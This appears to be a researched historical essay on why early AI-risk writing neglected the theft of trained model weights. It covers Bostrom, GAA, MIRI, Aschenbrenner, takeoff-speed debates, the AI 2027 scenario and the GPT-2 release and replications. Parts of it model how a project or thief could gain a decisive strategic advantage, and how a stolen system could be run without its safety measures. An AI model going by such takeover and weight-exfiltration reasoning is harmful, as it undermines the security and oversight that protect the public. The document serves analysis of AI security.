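Some people want nationalization for other reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving what he considers a weapon of mass destruction "in the hands of oligarchs". People can evidently want state control without thinking much about theft, as Tomasik's essay also shows.

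But Aschenbrenner, Harris and Harris, and Forethought all expect or propose a state-led project and treat security as essential to it, so the expectation of such a project can't have caused the neglect on its own. Recent authors can see, as Tomasik could not, that companies already hold valuable models and that other states want them. In 2013 no such model existed, and a reader of Tomasik's essay who wanted to protect the future project would have had to guess what a thief would take.

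## A focus on ideas and code instead of trained models

Before 2020, people who asked what an AI project should keep secret mostly thought of its ideas and code. This makes sense if the hard part of building advanced AI is discovering how to do it. It also fits ordinary software, where anyone with the source code can usually produce a working program quickly, so guarding the code also guards the product. A neural network's code, however, is of little use without expensive training.

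### What Bostrom thought a developer could share

Bostrom (2016) asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. *Global Policy* published a second version in 2017. The paper is a good test of whether people were thinking about trained models, because a list of what developers might release is an obvious place to mention them.

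Bostrom listed six things AI developers could be open about: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Openness about capabilities meant telling outsiders what AI can do and how fast it will probably improve, not giving them the system. When he used "openness" without qualification, he meant releasing code and software platforms and publishing algorithms and insights. Neither the list nor this definition includes trained weights. He also imagined a laboratory more open than any that existed, with webcams and microphones that would let outsiders follow research conversations and management meetings.

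He may have thought of a trained model as just another piece of software. He does discuss outside experts working with state-of-the-art AI systems, who would need the weights or at least access to a running copy. But treating the model as part of the code hides how valuable the weights can be even when the code is shared. In the journal version of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he writes that if everybody has the same algorithms or source code, the main remaining causes of differences in performance are unequal access to computation and data. Both are inputs to training, so a developer with ten times as much compute would train a better model from the same code. That model would then be the most valuable thing it had not shared, and a rival could remove the difference in performance by copying one file.

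Bostrom had well-informed help. He thanked Shulman, Muehlhauser, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind for comments and discussion, and he added Brundage to the acknowledgments in 2017. They may not have read every line, but if any of them suggested adding trained models to the list, Bostrom did not do so.

Bostrom wrote only about what developers choose to share, but his main worry about openness also applies to theft. Suppose a control method takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a long lead has time for this, but one with close competitors may lose its lead to a less careful team. The same problem arises if safety measures slow the AI down, as in Bostrom's example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Publishing code narrows the lead. A thief who copies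 the finished system narrows it more abruptly, and may be able to run the system without the safety measures.

Bostrom also suggested that a project could begin openly and become secretive when advanced AI was nearer, since anything it published early would have spread by then anyway. This works only if the project can become secretive when it decides to. A laboratory that has published nearly everything for years has had little practice keeping secrets, and he did not discuss how it would learn.

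### A race to collect ideas

In a footnote, Bostrom gives a small mathematical model of AI development. He wanted to know whether secrecy favors large research groups over small ones. In the model, building AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that a lone researcher has not had a particular idea after *y* years is *e*^(−*ry*), so the chance of having had it is

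*p* = 1 − *e*^(−*ry*).

A group of *n* researchers who share everything with one another finds ideas at *n* times the rate, so its chance of having each idea is

*q* = 1 − *e*^(−*rny*).

The ideas arrive independently, so the lone researcher has all of them with probability *p*^*k* and the group does with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

Suppose a researcher would have a given idea about once a century and works for ten years, so that *ry* = 0.1, and compare this person with a group of ten.

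| Ideas required | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.91% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | 293 times |

If AI takes three ideas and everyone works in secret, the larger group is 293 times as likely to succeed as a small one. If developers publish their ideas and only one is still missing, the larger group is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore helps small groups a great deal, provided that they are held back by a lack of ideas.

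In the model, ideas are also well worth stealing, since each stolen idea multiplies the lone researcher's chance by 1/*p*, or about 10.5. There is nothing else to steal, because a team with all *k* ideas has AI, and the calculation includes neither a trained model nor the cost of training one.

Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic and used it only to compare groups of different sizes, so it would be unfair to blame him for leaving out theft. But adding one term shows how much the omission matters. Let *c* be the chance that a team with all the ideas can also get the compute to train the system. A thief who steals every idea succeeds with probability *c*, while a thief who steals the trained system and has the hardware to run it succeeds almost certainly. If compute is plentiful and *c* is close to 1, the two thefts are worth about the same. If a small group has only a 2% chance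 (an invented figure) of getting the compute, the trained system is worth about fifty times as much to it as the complete set of ideas.

Bostrom thought that if hardware were the bottleneck, power over AI would follow existing wealth and political power more closely, because a small group is more likely to make a critical discovery than to control most of the world's computing power. He considered it unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck. He could have inferred that a group without much hardware might want a finished model, but he was asking who would win the race and did not consider theft by the losers.

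### What spies can carry away

*Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, a 2021 study whose author writes online as GAA, concluded that spying will probably matter less to the development of transformative AI if the scaling hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The argument is that if the leading project's advantage over its closest rivals is a simple, abstract idea, one spy can pass it on and the rivals can catch up. The historical example is the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The Soviet Union received the American design from two spies and copied it for its first test. The theft mattered more because the Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, leaving the Soviets with poorer ore. It would have been slow and expensive to separate enough uranium-235 from that ore for the simplest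 kind of bomb, but the ore was good enough for making plutonium.

GAA predicts that if the scaling hypothesis is true, AI will have no equivalent of the implosion design. Current techniques would be sufficient, and the missing pieces would be hardware and the willingness to pay for it. Stealing abstract ideas about algorithms would achieve little, because a spy cannot steal a data center.

That holds for ideas, but the opposite is true for weights. When a project's success depends more on spending, more of its value is in the trained model, and a rival who can't match the spending gains more by copying the model.

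A thief can steal a finished AI model as well as its design, but the history of nuclear weapons makes this easy to miss. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical documents to the Soviet Union, but the spy Alan Nunn May could supply only 162 micrograms of uranium-235. People who reason from this case will naturally focus on the designs. Aschenbrenner makes a closer comparison in *Situational Awareness* when he asks readers to imagine that the Nazis had received an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

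Stealing weights would also avoid two problems that limit ordinary espionage. The first is the work of checking and adapting what spies send. The historian Michael Gordin argues that this was so laborious for the Soviets that their atomic spying may have reduced uncertainty without saving any time. Another historian, David Holloway, thinks they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which suggests that spying saved two or three years. A thief can check that stolen weights work by running the model. The second problem is tacit knowledge, which experts have but cannot easily write down, such as a sense of which research directions are promising. GAA thinks spies would struggle to transfer it. But a finished model already contains the results of its developers' judgment, so a thief can use it without acquiring that judgment, at least until it is time to train the next model.

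GAA thought espionage would probably increase existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. But the short version of the study that GAA posted online never mentions stealing a trained model. By 2021, GPT-3 had made the scaling hypothesis much more credible, and computer scientists had been publishing on model extraction for about five years. GAA also considered what would follow if the hypothesis were true, so doubts about scaling can't explain the omission. Habit seems a likelier cause, since people who study spies are used to thinking of secrets as knowledge.

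### MIRI's unpublished research

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its research internal, an example of an organization guarding ideas. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the policy covered its research overall, and staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate its fear that safety research might also make AI more powerful. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that a programmer can be sure how large the rounding errors could be. It doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it would be best to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Discoveries like that might unintentionally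 speed up AI, and MIRI saw no reliable way to tell in advance which kind it would make. It therefore favored delaying the release of its discoveries, possibly for a very long time.

The policy made most sense if advanced AI was still far off. MIRI reasoned that if deep learning was already close to producing AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence how people built it, so publishing would do less harm. Many of its staff thought it at least plausible that AGI would arrive soon, but MIRI did not want a policy that was safe only if it did. So trained models would badly need protection in the same situation where MIRI's ideas needed it least, when existing methods were almost good enough to build AGI.

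This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because MIRI was not focusing on deep neural networks. It produced theories that, by its own account, practical researchers did not use, such as logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its valuable products were ideas, so it would have guarded ideas whatever it thought about weights. The policy does show that people in the field would accept serious drawbacks to keep information private, since MIRI adopted it expecting to disappoint many people interested in AI safety.

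### Why methods might deserve more protection

There is a good case for worrying about methods first, because a thief who learns them can keep training better models, while a stolen model does not improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute language models require to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, two years of unpublished methods would give a developer about the same advantage as having eight times as many chips. The same trend makes stolen models lose value, because after two years someone who had kept up with the methods could match the stolen model with an eighth of the compute it originally took.

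The case for protecting ideas and code rather than trained models was stronger in 2016 than it is now. No model of that time was close to AGI, so stealing one would have done little to help someone build AGI. If AGI depended on insights that nobody had yet had, those insights would be the part of a project's work that still mattered decades later.

But researchers at leading companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results at conferences and posted them online. Bostrom thought organizations had a selfish reason to allow this, because the most capable young researchers wanted to build reputations and preferred employers who let them publish. Ideas also spread as staff and interns moved between organizations. Nobody has to steal what a company publishes, so people who worried about the spread of ideas asked whether companies should publish less.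 The focus on ideas probably led people to neglect security mainly because they were thinking about publication policy and hardly considered theft.

The focus on ideas can't explain the neglect by itself, though. Yudkowsky also cared mainly about code, but he demanded enough security to hold off a major government. Bostrom and MIRI did not compare methods with trained models, so the good arguments for putting methods first can't be the reason they did so.

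### Secrets or weights?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that companies needed the strongest security for their algorithmic secrets years before they needed it for their weights. He thought that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much without the methods behind it. But companies were already developing the methods that would eventually produce AGI, and he thought anyone could learn them at a party in San Francisco.

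Aschenbrenner's reasoning agrees with GAA's. He expected developers to reach a "data wall", where they run short of training data and extra compute stops helping. Getting past it would take new ideas, perhaps in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, or in synthetic data, which AI generates for training. If existing methods are not enough, ideas become worth stealing again. There were also more secrets to steal than when Bostrom wrote, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances.

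He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times the compute. American export controls on chips perhaps tripled what Chinese companies paid for compute. A Chinese company with the same budget as an American one would then get a third of the compute and, at the low end of his range, use it a tenth as efficiently, so its training run would be worth a thirtieth of the American one. Stealing the methods would raise that to a third, for later models as well. If the company stole the weights instead, it would have one model as good as the American company's, but its own next training run would still be worth only a thirtieth as much.

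Whether stolen weights or stolen methods are worth more depends on who steals them. A terrorist group could not train a frontier model even with perfect instructions, so the weights are worth far more to it than the methods. Aschenbrenner worried about terrorists and rogue states too, but his ranking of methods above weights makes most sense for a rival like China, which has enough chips and engineers to use the methods.

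It also matters whether anyone can protect the secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain them, in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from the least capable to the most. An employee can accidentally reveal a method in casual conversation. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important algorithmic secrets. In Nevo's example, a company with fifty employees has a 36% chance of keeping a secret. With a thousand employees, it would have to be 99.9% sure of each one to have the same chance.

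Aschenbrenner thought the problem was manageable because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, some of which keep strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour. Brundage is more concerned about the drawbacks of dividing up information. Fewer people look at each problem, which may slow research, and employees take secrets with them when they change jobs anyway. Aschenbrenner replied to this kind of objection that a 10% slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but the country would be better off if every company accepted it than if rivals stole everything. This supports regulation more than action by any one company. If secrets are likely to leak regardless, a company might reduce the danger more by spending its money on protecting the weights, even if the secrets are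 worth more.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for methods, to go with the five that RAND had already defined for weights. They don't say which asset matters more, and leave each company to choose its levels. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. But protecting the methods also requires protecting the weights, because a thief can work out some of the methods from them.

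The distinction may not last. Aschenbrenner said the scenario that kept him up at night was the theft of the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that China could use such a model to automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind. It would then need other people's secrets less, because the stolen model could look for new methods itself. He thought adequate protection for weights would take years to build and wanted companies to start at once. Bostrom, Shulman and others had been writing about AI that improves AI since well before 2016, so they could have made the same argument for guarding the finished system.

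## The expectation that AI would improve too fast for theft to matter

A thief needs time to turn a stolen AI system into an advantage. If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader may have won before the thief gets the copy working, so guarding the system would protect very little. Many people who wrote about AI risk before 2020 took a fast takeoff seriously, which could help explain why they paid little attention to theft. But hardly anyone gave this reason in writing. A passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) seems to come closest to stating it.

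### Comparing the thief's delay with the length of takeoff

Let *S* be the time a thief needs to get useful work from a stolen system, including copying the files, working out how to run them and finding enough suitable chips. Let *T* be the length of takeoff, and suppose the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage when takeoff ends. A thief who steals the system on the day takeoff begins can use it before takeoff ends only if *S* is less than *T*.

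Suppose a thief steals the weights as takeoff begins and needs two months (*S*) to get a working copy. If takeoff (*T*) lasts one week, the thief gets the copy more than seven weeks after the leader has won, and the theft is worthless. If takeoff lasts two years, the thief has a working copy for the last 22 months, over 90% of takeoff, and the theft could change the outcome.

Even a thief who is not too late falls behind during the delay. If AI makes the leader's research *k* times faster, a thief delayed by *S* falls behind by *kS* of ordinary progress. With a two-month delay, that is 20 months of progress when *k* is 10 and nearly 17 years when *k* is 100. This is why Shulman and Armstrong thought rivals a few months behind could be many technological generations behind.

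### What Bostrom wrote about watching the leader

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace summarized the chapter for a LessWrong reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom thought a faster takeoff would widen the gap between the leader and everyone else, while the spread of ideas could narrow it. In some historical technology races, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead, which is long enough to complete a takeoff lasting weeks before the runner-up starts its own.

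He added that the second project could start its own takeoff before the first had finished and still be far behind when the first reached superintelligence. In an invented example, a system's ability is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of days until it becomes superintelligent, and the second project stays five days behind throughout. When the leader has 25 days to go, its system is 1.2 times as capable as the other. With one day to go it is 6 times as capable, and with a tenth of a day to go it is 51 times as capable.

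Bostrom also expected that governments might monitor or take control of AI projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. He thought large projects would be easy to watch, but a small one designed to be secret from the start might be hard to find. He had therefore considered states spying on AI developers, but none of the twelve points in Grace's summary of the chapter is about a state copying the finished system.

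In the comments, a reader called Larks suggested that a group with access to the leader's code could simply run it on noticing that the leader was running it. As Larks read page 82, Bostrom argued that such a group would still need months to change its approach, and that the leader could complete its takeoff in that time. Larks didn't see why the group would need so long. The leader might disguise the code or guard its computers more carefully, but Larks thought anyone able to monitor a rival that closely was probably a government and could afford a team to reverse-engineer the system.

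Another reader, pcm, replied that there seemed to be nothing on page 82 about access to code, and asked whether Larks had inferred it from "closely monitor". Larks confirmed this and conceded that Bostrom perhaps meant something less than access to the codebase.

If pcm was right, the months Bostrom described are the time it takes to imitate a rival, which is a poor estimate of *S*. A group that learns the leader's approach must still write the software and train a system, while someone who steals the trained system can skip that work. Larks and pcm discussed only code.

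Around 2020 a third reader, DanielFilan, suggested that even a group with the code might be slow to use it. The group might take a while to accept that its own technology wouldn't overtake the leader's, and the code might be written for slightly different computing resources. Both delays are plausible for a group that gets the code unexpectedly, but a state that had planned the theft could have made its decision and bought the right hardware beforehand, making *S* much shorter than two months.

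Larks came even closer to the modern concern in another comment, which considered how countries might cheat on an international AI collaboration. To break away from a shared nuclear project, Larks wrote, a country has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, but to start its own AI project it might only have to "steal some thumb drives". Grace also proposed studying how well innovative projects keep secrets as they grow, with the Manhattan Project, Bletchley Park and Google X among the cases. Members of this community evidently saw the problem in 2014, but they gave it only a few lines in a discussion of 60 comments.

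### Would one project pull away from the rest?

A fast takeoff protects the leader only if it happens inside one project. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about whether it would in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve itself until it outclassed the rest of the world, while Hanson expected AI to develop more like other technologies, with advances spreading between many projects.

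According to Grace, Hanson thought the disagreement was about whether anyone would find "architectural" innovations, meaning changes to a system's overall design that have a large effect. In nine years of working in AI, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He thought that getting many details right mattered more, and that researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had already found.

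Yudkowsky's position provides the best argument for ignoring theft, if takeoff is a surprise as well as fast. If the system that takes off looked like a dozen others the week before, spies would have had no reason to target it, especially if it belonged to a small, unknown project. By the time its importance was obvious, a theft would come too late to matter.

Hanson's position gives a different reason to worry less about theft. If advances spread freely, no project gets far ahead, and a thief gains only what it would soon have had anyway. But if an AI's ability depends on thousands of details, a rival would gain little from learning one of the leader's secrets and much more from copying the finished system, which contains all those details. Stealing the system could then be the most useful kind of spying, at least for a rival cut off from the usual exchange of ideas.

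Yudkowsky did not conclude that speed made security unnecessary, because he expected a project to have a working AGI for at least a year before it could use it safely. The system would not help the project win during that time, and the safety work he wanted would give thieves more time to steal and use it. If a careful leader waited a year and a thief needed two months to get a copy, the thief could run it at full power for ten months before the leader did.

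### Why a slow takeoff makes a stolen model useful for longer

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That system would already transform the world. The economy would grow almost as fast as with the better AI, and military capabilities would be almost as great.

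Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown recently. There would therefore be years in which AI short of superintelligence was enormously valuable. A thief who needed two months to get a stolen model working would lose about 4% of a four-year period. The copy would fall behind as the leader improved its systems, and the thief might want to steal a newer one, but there would be no single date after which theft was pointless.

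People who expected a slow takeoff did not necessarily worry about theft either. In a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 post, Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or in wartime at least through a country or coalition. A small group normally sells or leases its technology, because the technology is more useful when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. If the technology will spread anyway, theft is just one more way for it to spread. This is some comfort to someone worried about one group dominating the world, but much less to someone worried about misuse, because a company can cut off a dangerous customer's access but not a thief's.

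Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. In what appears to be his later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he recalled having put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% and raised it to 40–50%. Even a 50% chance of a fast takeoff would reduce the expected benefit of preventing theft by at most half, which is a weak reason to ignore theft.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but argued that a short lead could still be decisive. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. A project would need a lead of three years to be in the same position if change were 10 times faster, and about four months if it were 100 times faster.

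He thought a project could build up such a lead because spying would not speed up along with research. Companies and governments would still consist of people, so secrets would leak at roughly today's rate while each month's secrets became worth much more. In his simple model, every project can use all the published innovations plus those it has kept secret. If the leader has kept 50 innovations secret and the runner-up 40, for example, the leader is 10 ahead, even if the other projects together make far more discoveries than the leader does.

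In the model, one theft could also matter a great deal, because a thief who copies the leader's system gets the benefit of all 50 innovations at once, while spies who pick them up one at a time might never catch up. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on good security, since the leading project keeps its advantage only if it keeps leaks and spying low. He noted that England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He expected an AI project to leak less than a whole economy, but he was not confident and wanted someone to study the question in depth. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version.

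### Stealing the system before takeoff begins

The main objection to the argument from speed is that a thief can steal the system before takeoff begins. Suppose the theft happens *b* before takeoff, the thief needs *S* to get the stolen copy working, and takeoff lasts *T*. The thief then has a working copy before takeoff ends whenever *S* is less than *b* + *T*. If *S* is two months and *T* is one week, stealing the system about eight weeks before takeoff is enough. A thief who steals it two months before has it running on the day the leader's takeoff begins. If the stolen version is good enough to start an intelligence explosion, the thief can start one at the same time as the leader.

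A fast takeoff makes this theft more valuable. When progress is slow, the advantage from a stolen model fades as better models appear. But if the next few weeks will determine who dominates the world, a copy of the last model before takeoff might be worth more than any other secret the leader has.

The two sides won't be exactly level, because the leader will have improved its system during those two months, and a small gap can grow very large when progress accelerates. A thief with fewer chips will fall further behind. But the thief may skip the safety tests that delay the leader, and so start first. The outcome depends at least as much on computing power and caution as on speed.

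A thief who expects to be caught and locked out after the first attempt must also judge when to act, since a model copied too early may not be able to start a takeoff. A thief with lasting access to the leader's computers could avoid this problem by copying each new version.

Believing in a fast takeoff is a reason to build defenses for model weights early, because they take time to build. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) rates a company's security by which class of attackers it has a 95% chance of stopping from stealing a frontier model in under two months. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states. Dean expects that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. If takeoff lasts less than a year, a company that starts this work when takeoff begins will finish too late.

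### Rapid progress and theft in "AI 2027"

Dean's forecast accompanies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future. The story has a fast takeoff, yet the theft of a model's weights is one of its main events. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Its executives realize that security has become more important, because stealing the weights of their model Agent-1 could speed up China's research by nearly 50%. Before that, the worst they had to fear was a leak of algorithmic secrets.

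Chinese intelligence believes it can steal Agent-1's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk finding it too well guarded. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain has AI that codes better than any human the next month, and superintelligence by December.

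The theft helps China a great deal, but not enough to win. Dean puts China about six months behind until it steals the weights. In August it is two months behind, and its leading project has deployed the stolen model and trained it further. But China has only 10% of the world's computing power, against OpenBrain's 20%, and its AI speeds up research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain's. At OpenBrain's speed, two months of research equals about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Some Chinese officials want to steal the weights again, and others want to act against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

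*AI 2027* is a story, so it doesn't prove that a real theft would go the way its fictional one does, though the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It does show that someone can expect a very fast takeoff and still think theft matters. The team thought AI could go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything in about a year, but that it could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, a range of about ten weeks to five years. If the thief needs two months to put the weights to use, a theft on the first day is useful for less than two weeks at the fast end and for nearly the whole period at the slow end.

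Members of the team have revised their forecasts several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the figure to 70–90%. They also made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model, because a developer has to retrain a system before it benefits from better methods, and that delay gives a thief a little more time.

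By November the forecasters had come to expect faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. This put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

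Security has kept up with the scenario less well. In the story, OpenBrain reaches level 3 by the middle of 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though it said the weights themselves might be better protected. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI companies into one national effort, as happens in the story. Dean thought the leading companies would need 12 months of work to keep out the most capable states. If the November forecast is right, AI may be able to take over their research before they could finish that work.

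## Cheap models and the rebuilding of GPT-2 in 2019

A thief also has little reason to steal a model that is cheap to build. In 2019, two master's students rebuilt GPT-2, then one of the best language models, with computing time that Google gave them. A single training run used about $50,000 worth of it. People who thought of AI as models like this had little reason to worry about theft. This explanation is easier to test than the others because the students described how they rebuilt a model that its developer had withheld.

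### When theft costs less than training

Let *A* be the cost of an attack, *R* the cost of training an equivalent model, and *V* the value to the thief of having the model sooner. A theft that is certain to succeed pays only if

*A* < *R* + *V*.

Suppose breaking into a company costs $1 million, an invented figure. If the company's model costs $50,000 to train, the thief loses money unless the time saved is worth more than $950,000. Stealing a model that costs $100 million to train would save the thief $99 million, before counting the value of the time saved.

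An attack can fail, and a thief who fails must still train a model. If the chance of success is *p*, the condition becomes *A* < *p*(*R* + *V*). If we ignore the value of time, the $1 million attack on the $100 million model is worth trying if it has more than a 1% chance of success. The same attack on the $50,000 model would lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

These results also depend on the price of the attack. If an employee would copy the file for a $10,000 bribe, even the $50,000 model would be worth stealing. But the thief would save only $40,000 and some time, which is a small reward for a crime.

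Many developers of the period gave their models away, so there was nothing to steal. Google posted BERT, a language model from 2018, for anyone to download. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), one benefit of such releases is that people may be able to adapt the models to languages with little written text. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that the AI community was "usually extremely open" about sharing trained models, which is why OpenAI's decision to withhold one surprised people.

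Toby Shevlane studied this custom for his Oxford doctorate and interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. He explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that researchers shared trained models for scientific reasons. The most complete description of a model is the model itself, and other researchers need it to check that it performs as its developers say. Researchers therefore routinely put code and weights online when they published a paper, and their colleagues treated the models as scientific results rather than as potentially dangerous machines.

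### Why OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but released only the smallest of its four versions and withheld the training data and training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. Yet even on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or the singer Miley Cyrus, only about half of the model's samples were reasonable.

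Some OpenAI staff had been worried for months. An employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered colleagues warning against a release before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron later generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport, and was struck by how good the output had become. OpenAI also expected other laboratories to build similar models. In January 2019, Google researchers listed writing long, realistic articles among the possible uses of a similar system. Cameron and others wanted to shape the discussion before other laboratories released their models in the usual way.

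They were also thinking about later models. Cameron admitted that the decision was partly symbolic, but argued that AI was advancing quickly and that researchers had to start changing their publishing habits while the idea still seemed like a joke. Otherwise they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter a great deal.

OpenAI did not have a full plan at first. According to MIT Technology Review, it adopted the term "staged release" only in May, to describe publishing larger and larger versions of the model while watching for misuse.

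| Date in 2019 | Version released | Share of the full model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% |

(OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

In May, OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners. It later named four universities and institutes, which studied whether the model's text convinced readers, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its output. A license barred these partners from sharing the model.

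The partners' results made the final release easier to justify. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the half-size version already online, which scored 6.72. When OpenAI published the full weights in November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Cameron told Shevlane that the number of similar models in circulation also influenced the decision.

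Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team at the time, wrote about the episode in an essay five years later. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he drew a lesson from financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. He said he would publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

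In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project and 600 to 800 euros on cloud services. Google lent him its AI chips, called TPUs, for free through a program for researchers. He told Shevlane that this compute was worth about $43,000. Leahy had never used TPUs or built a transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-2 is. He also told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need".

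Clark and some of GPT-2's developers quickly called Leahy and explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, with examples from Russian disinformation campaigns. Leahy took the concerns more seriously after the call but still leaned toward publishing.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, who thought that releasing this particular model would do little harm but would set a bad precedent. Shlegeris argued that developers of far more dangerous systems would one day need time to make them safe, and that they should be able to take it without ridicule or pressure from rivals. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model to himself, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break a norm that might turn out to be important.

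It then turned out that the copy was poor. Researchers often compare language models by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 had perplexities of about 19, 9 and 37 on three standard tests. Leahy reported in an *Addendum* to his announcement that his copy had perplexities of 44, 109 and 202. He doubted that it wrote as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

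Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He blamed differences in the training setup, parts of which he had to guess because the GPT-2 paper left out details. He thought the faults would be easy to fix, and the lead developer of a similar model told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data. Still, Leahy's experience shows that someone with the paper, much of the code and enough chips could end up with a bad model, a risk that stealing the weights would have avoided.

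### OpenGPT-2

On August 22, 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released a working copy of GPT-2. Neither had any experience with language modeling. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost of training the model from scratch with their code at about $50,000 at cloud prices.

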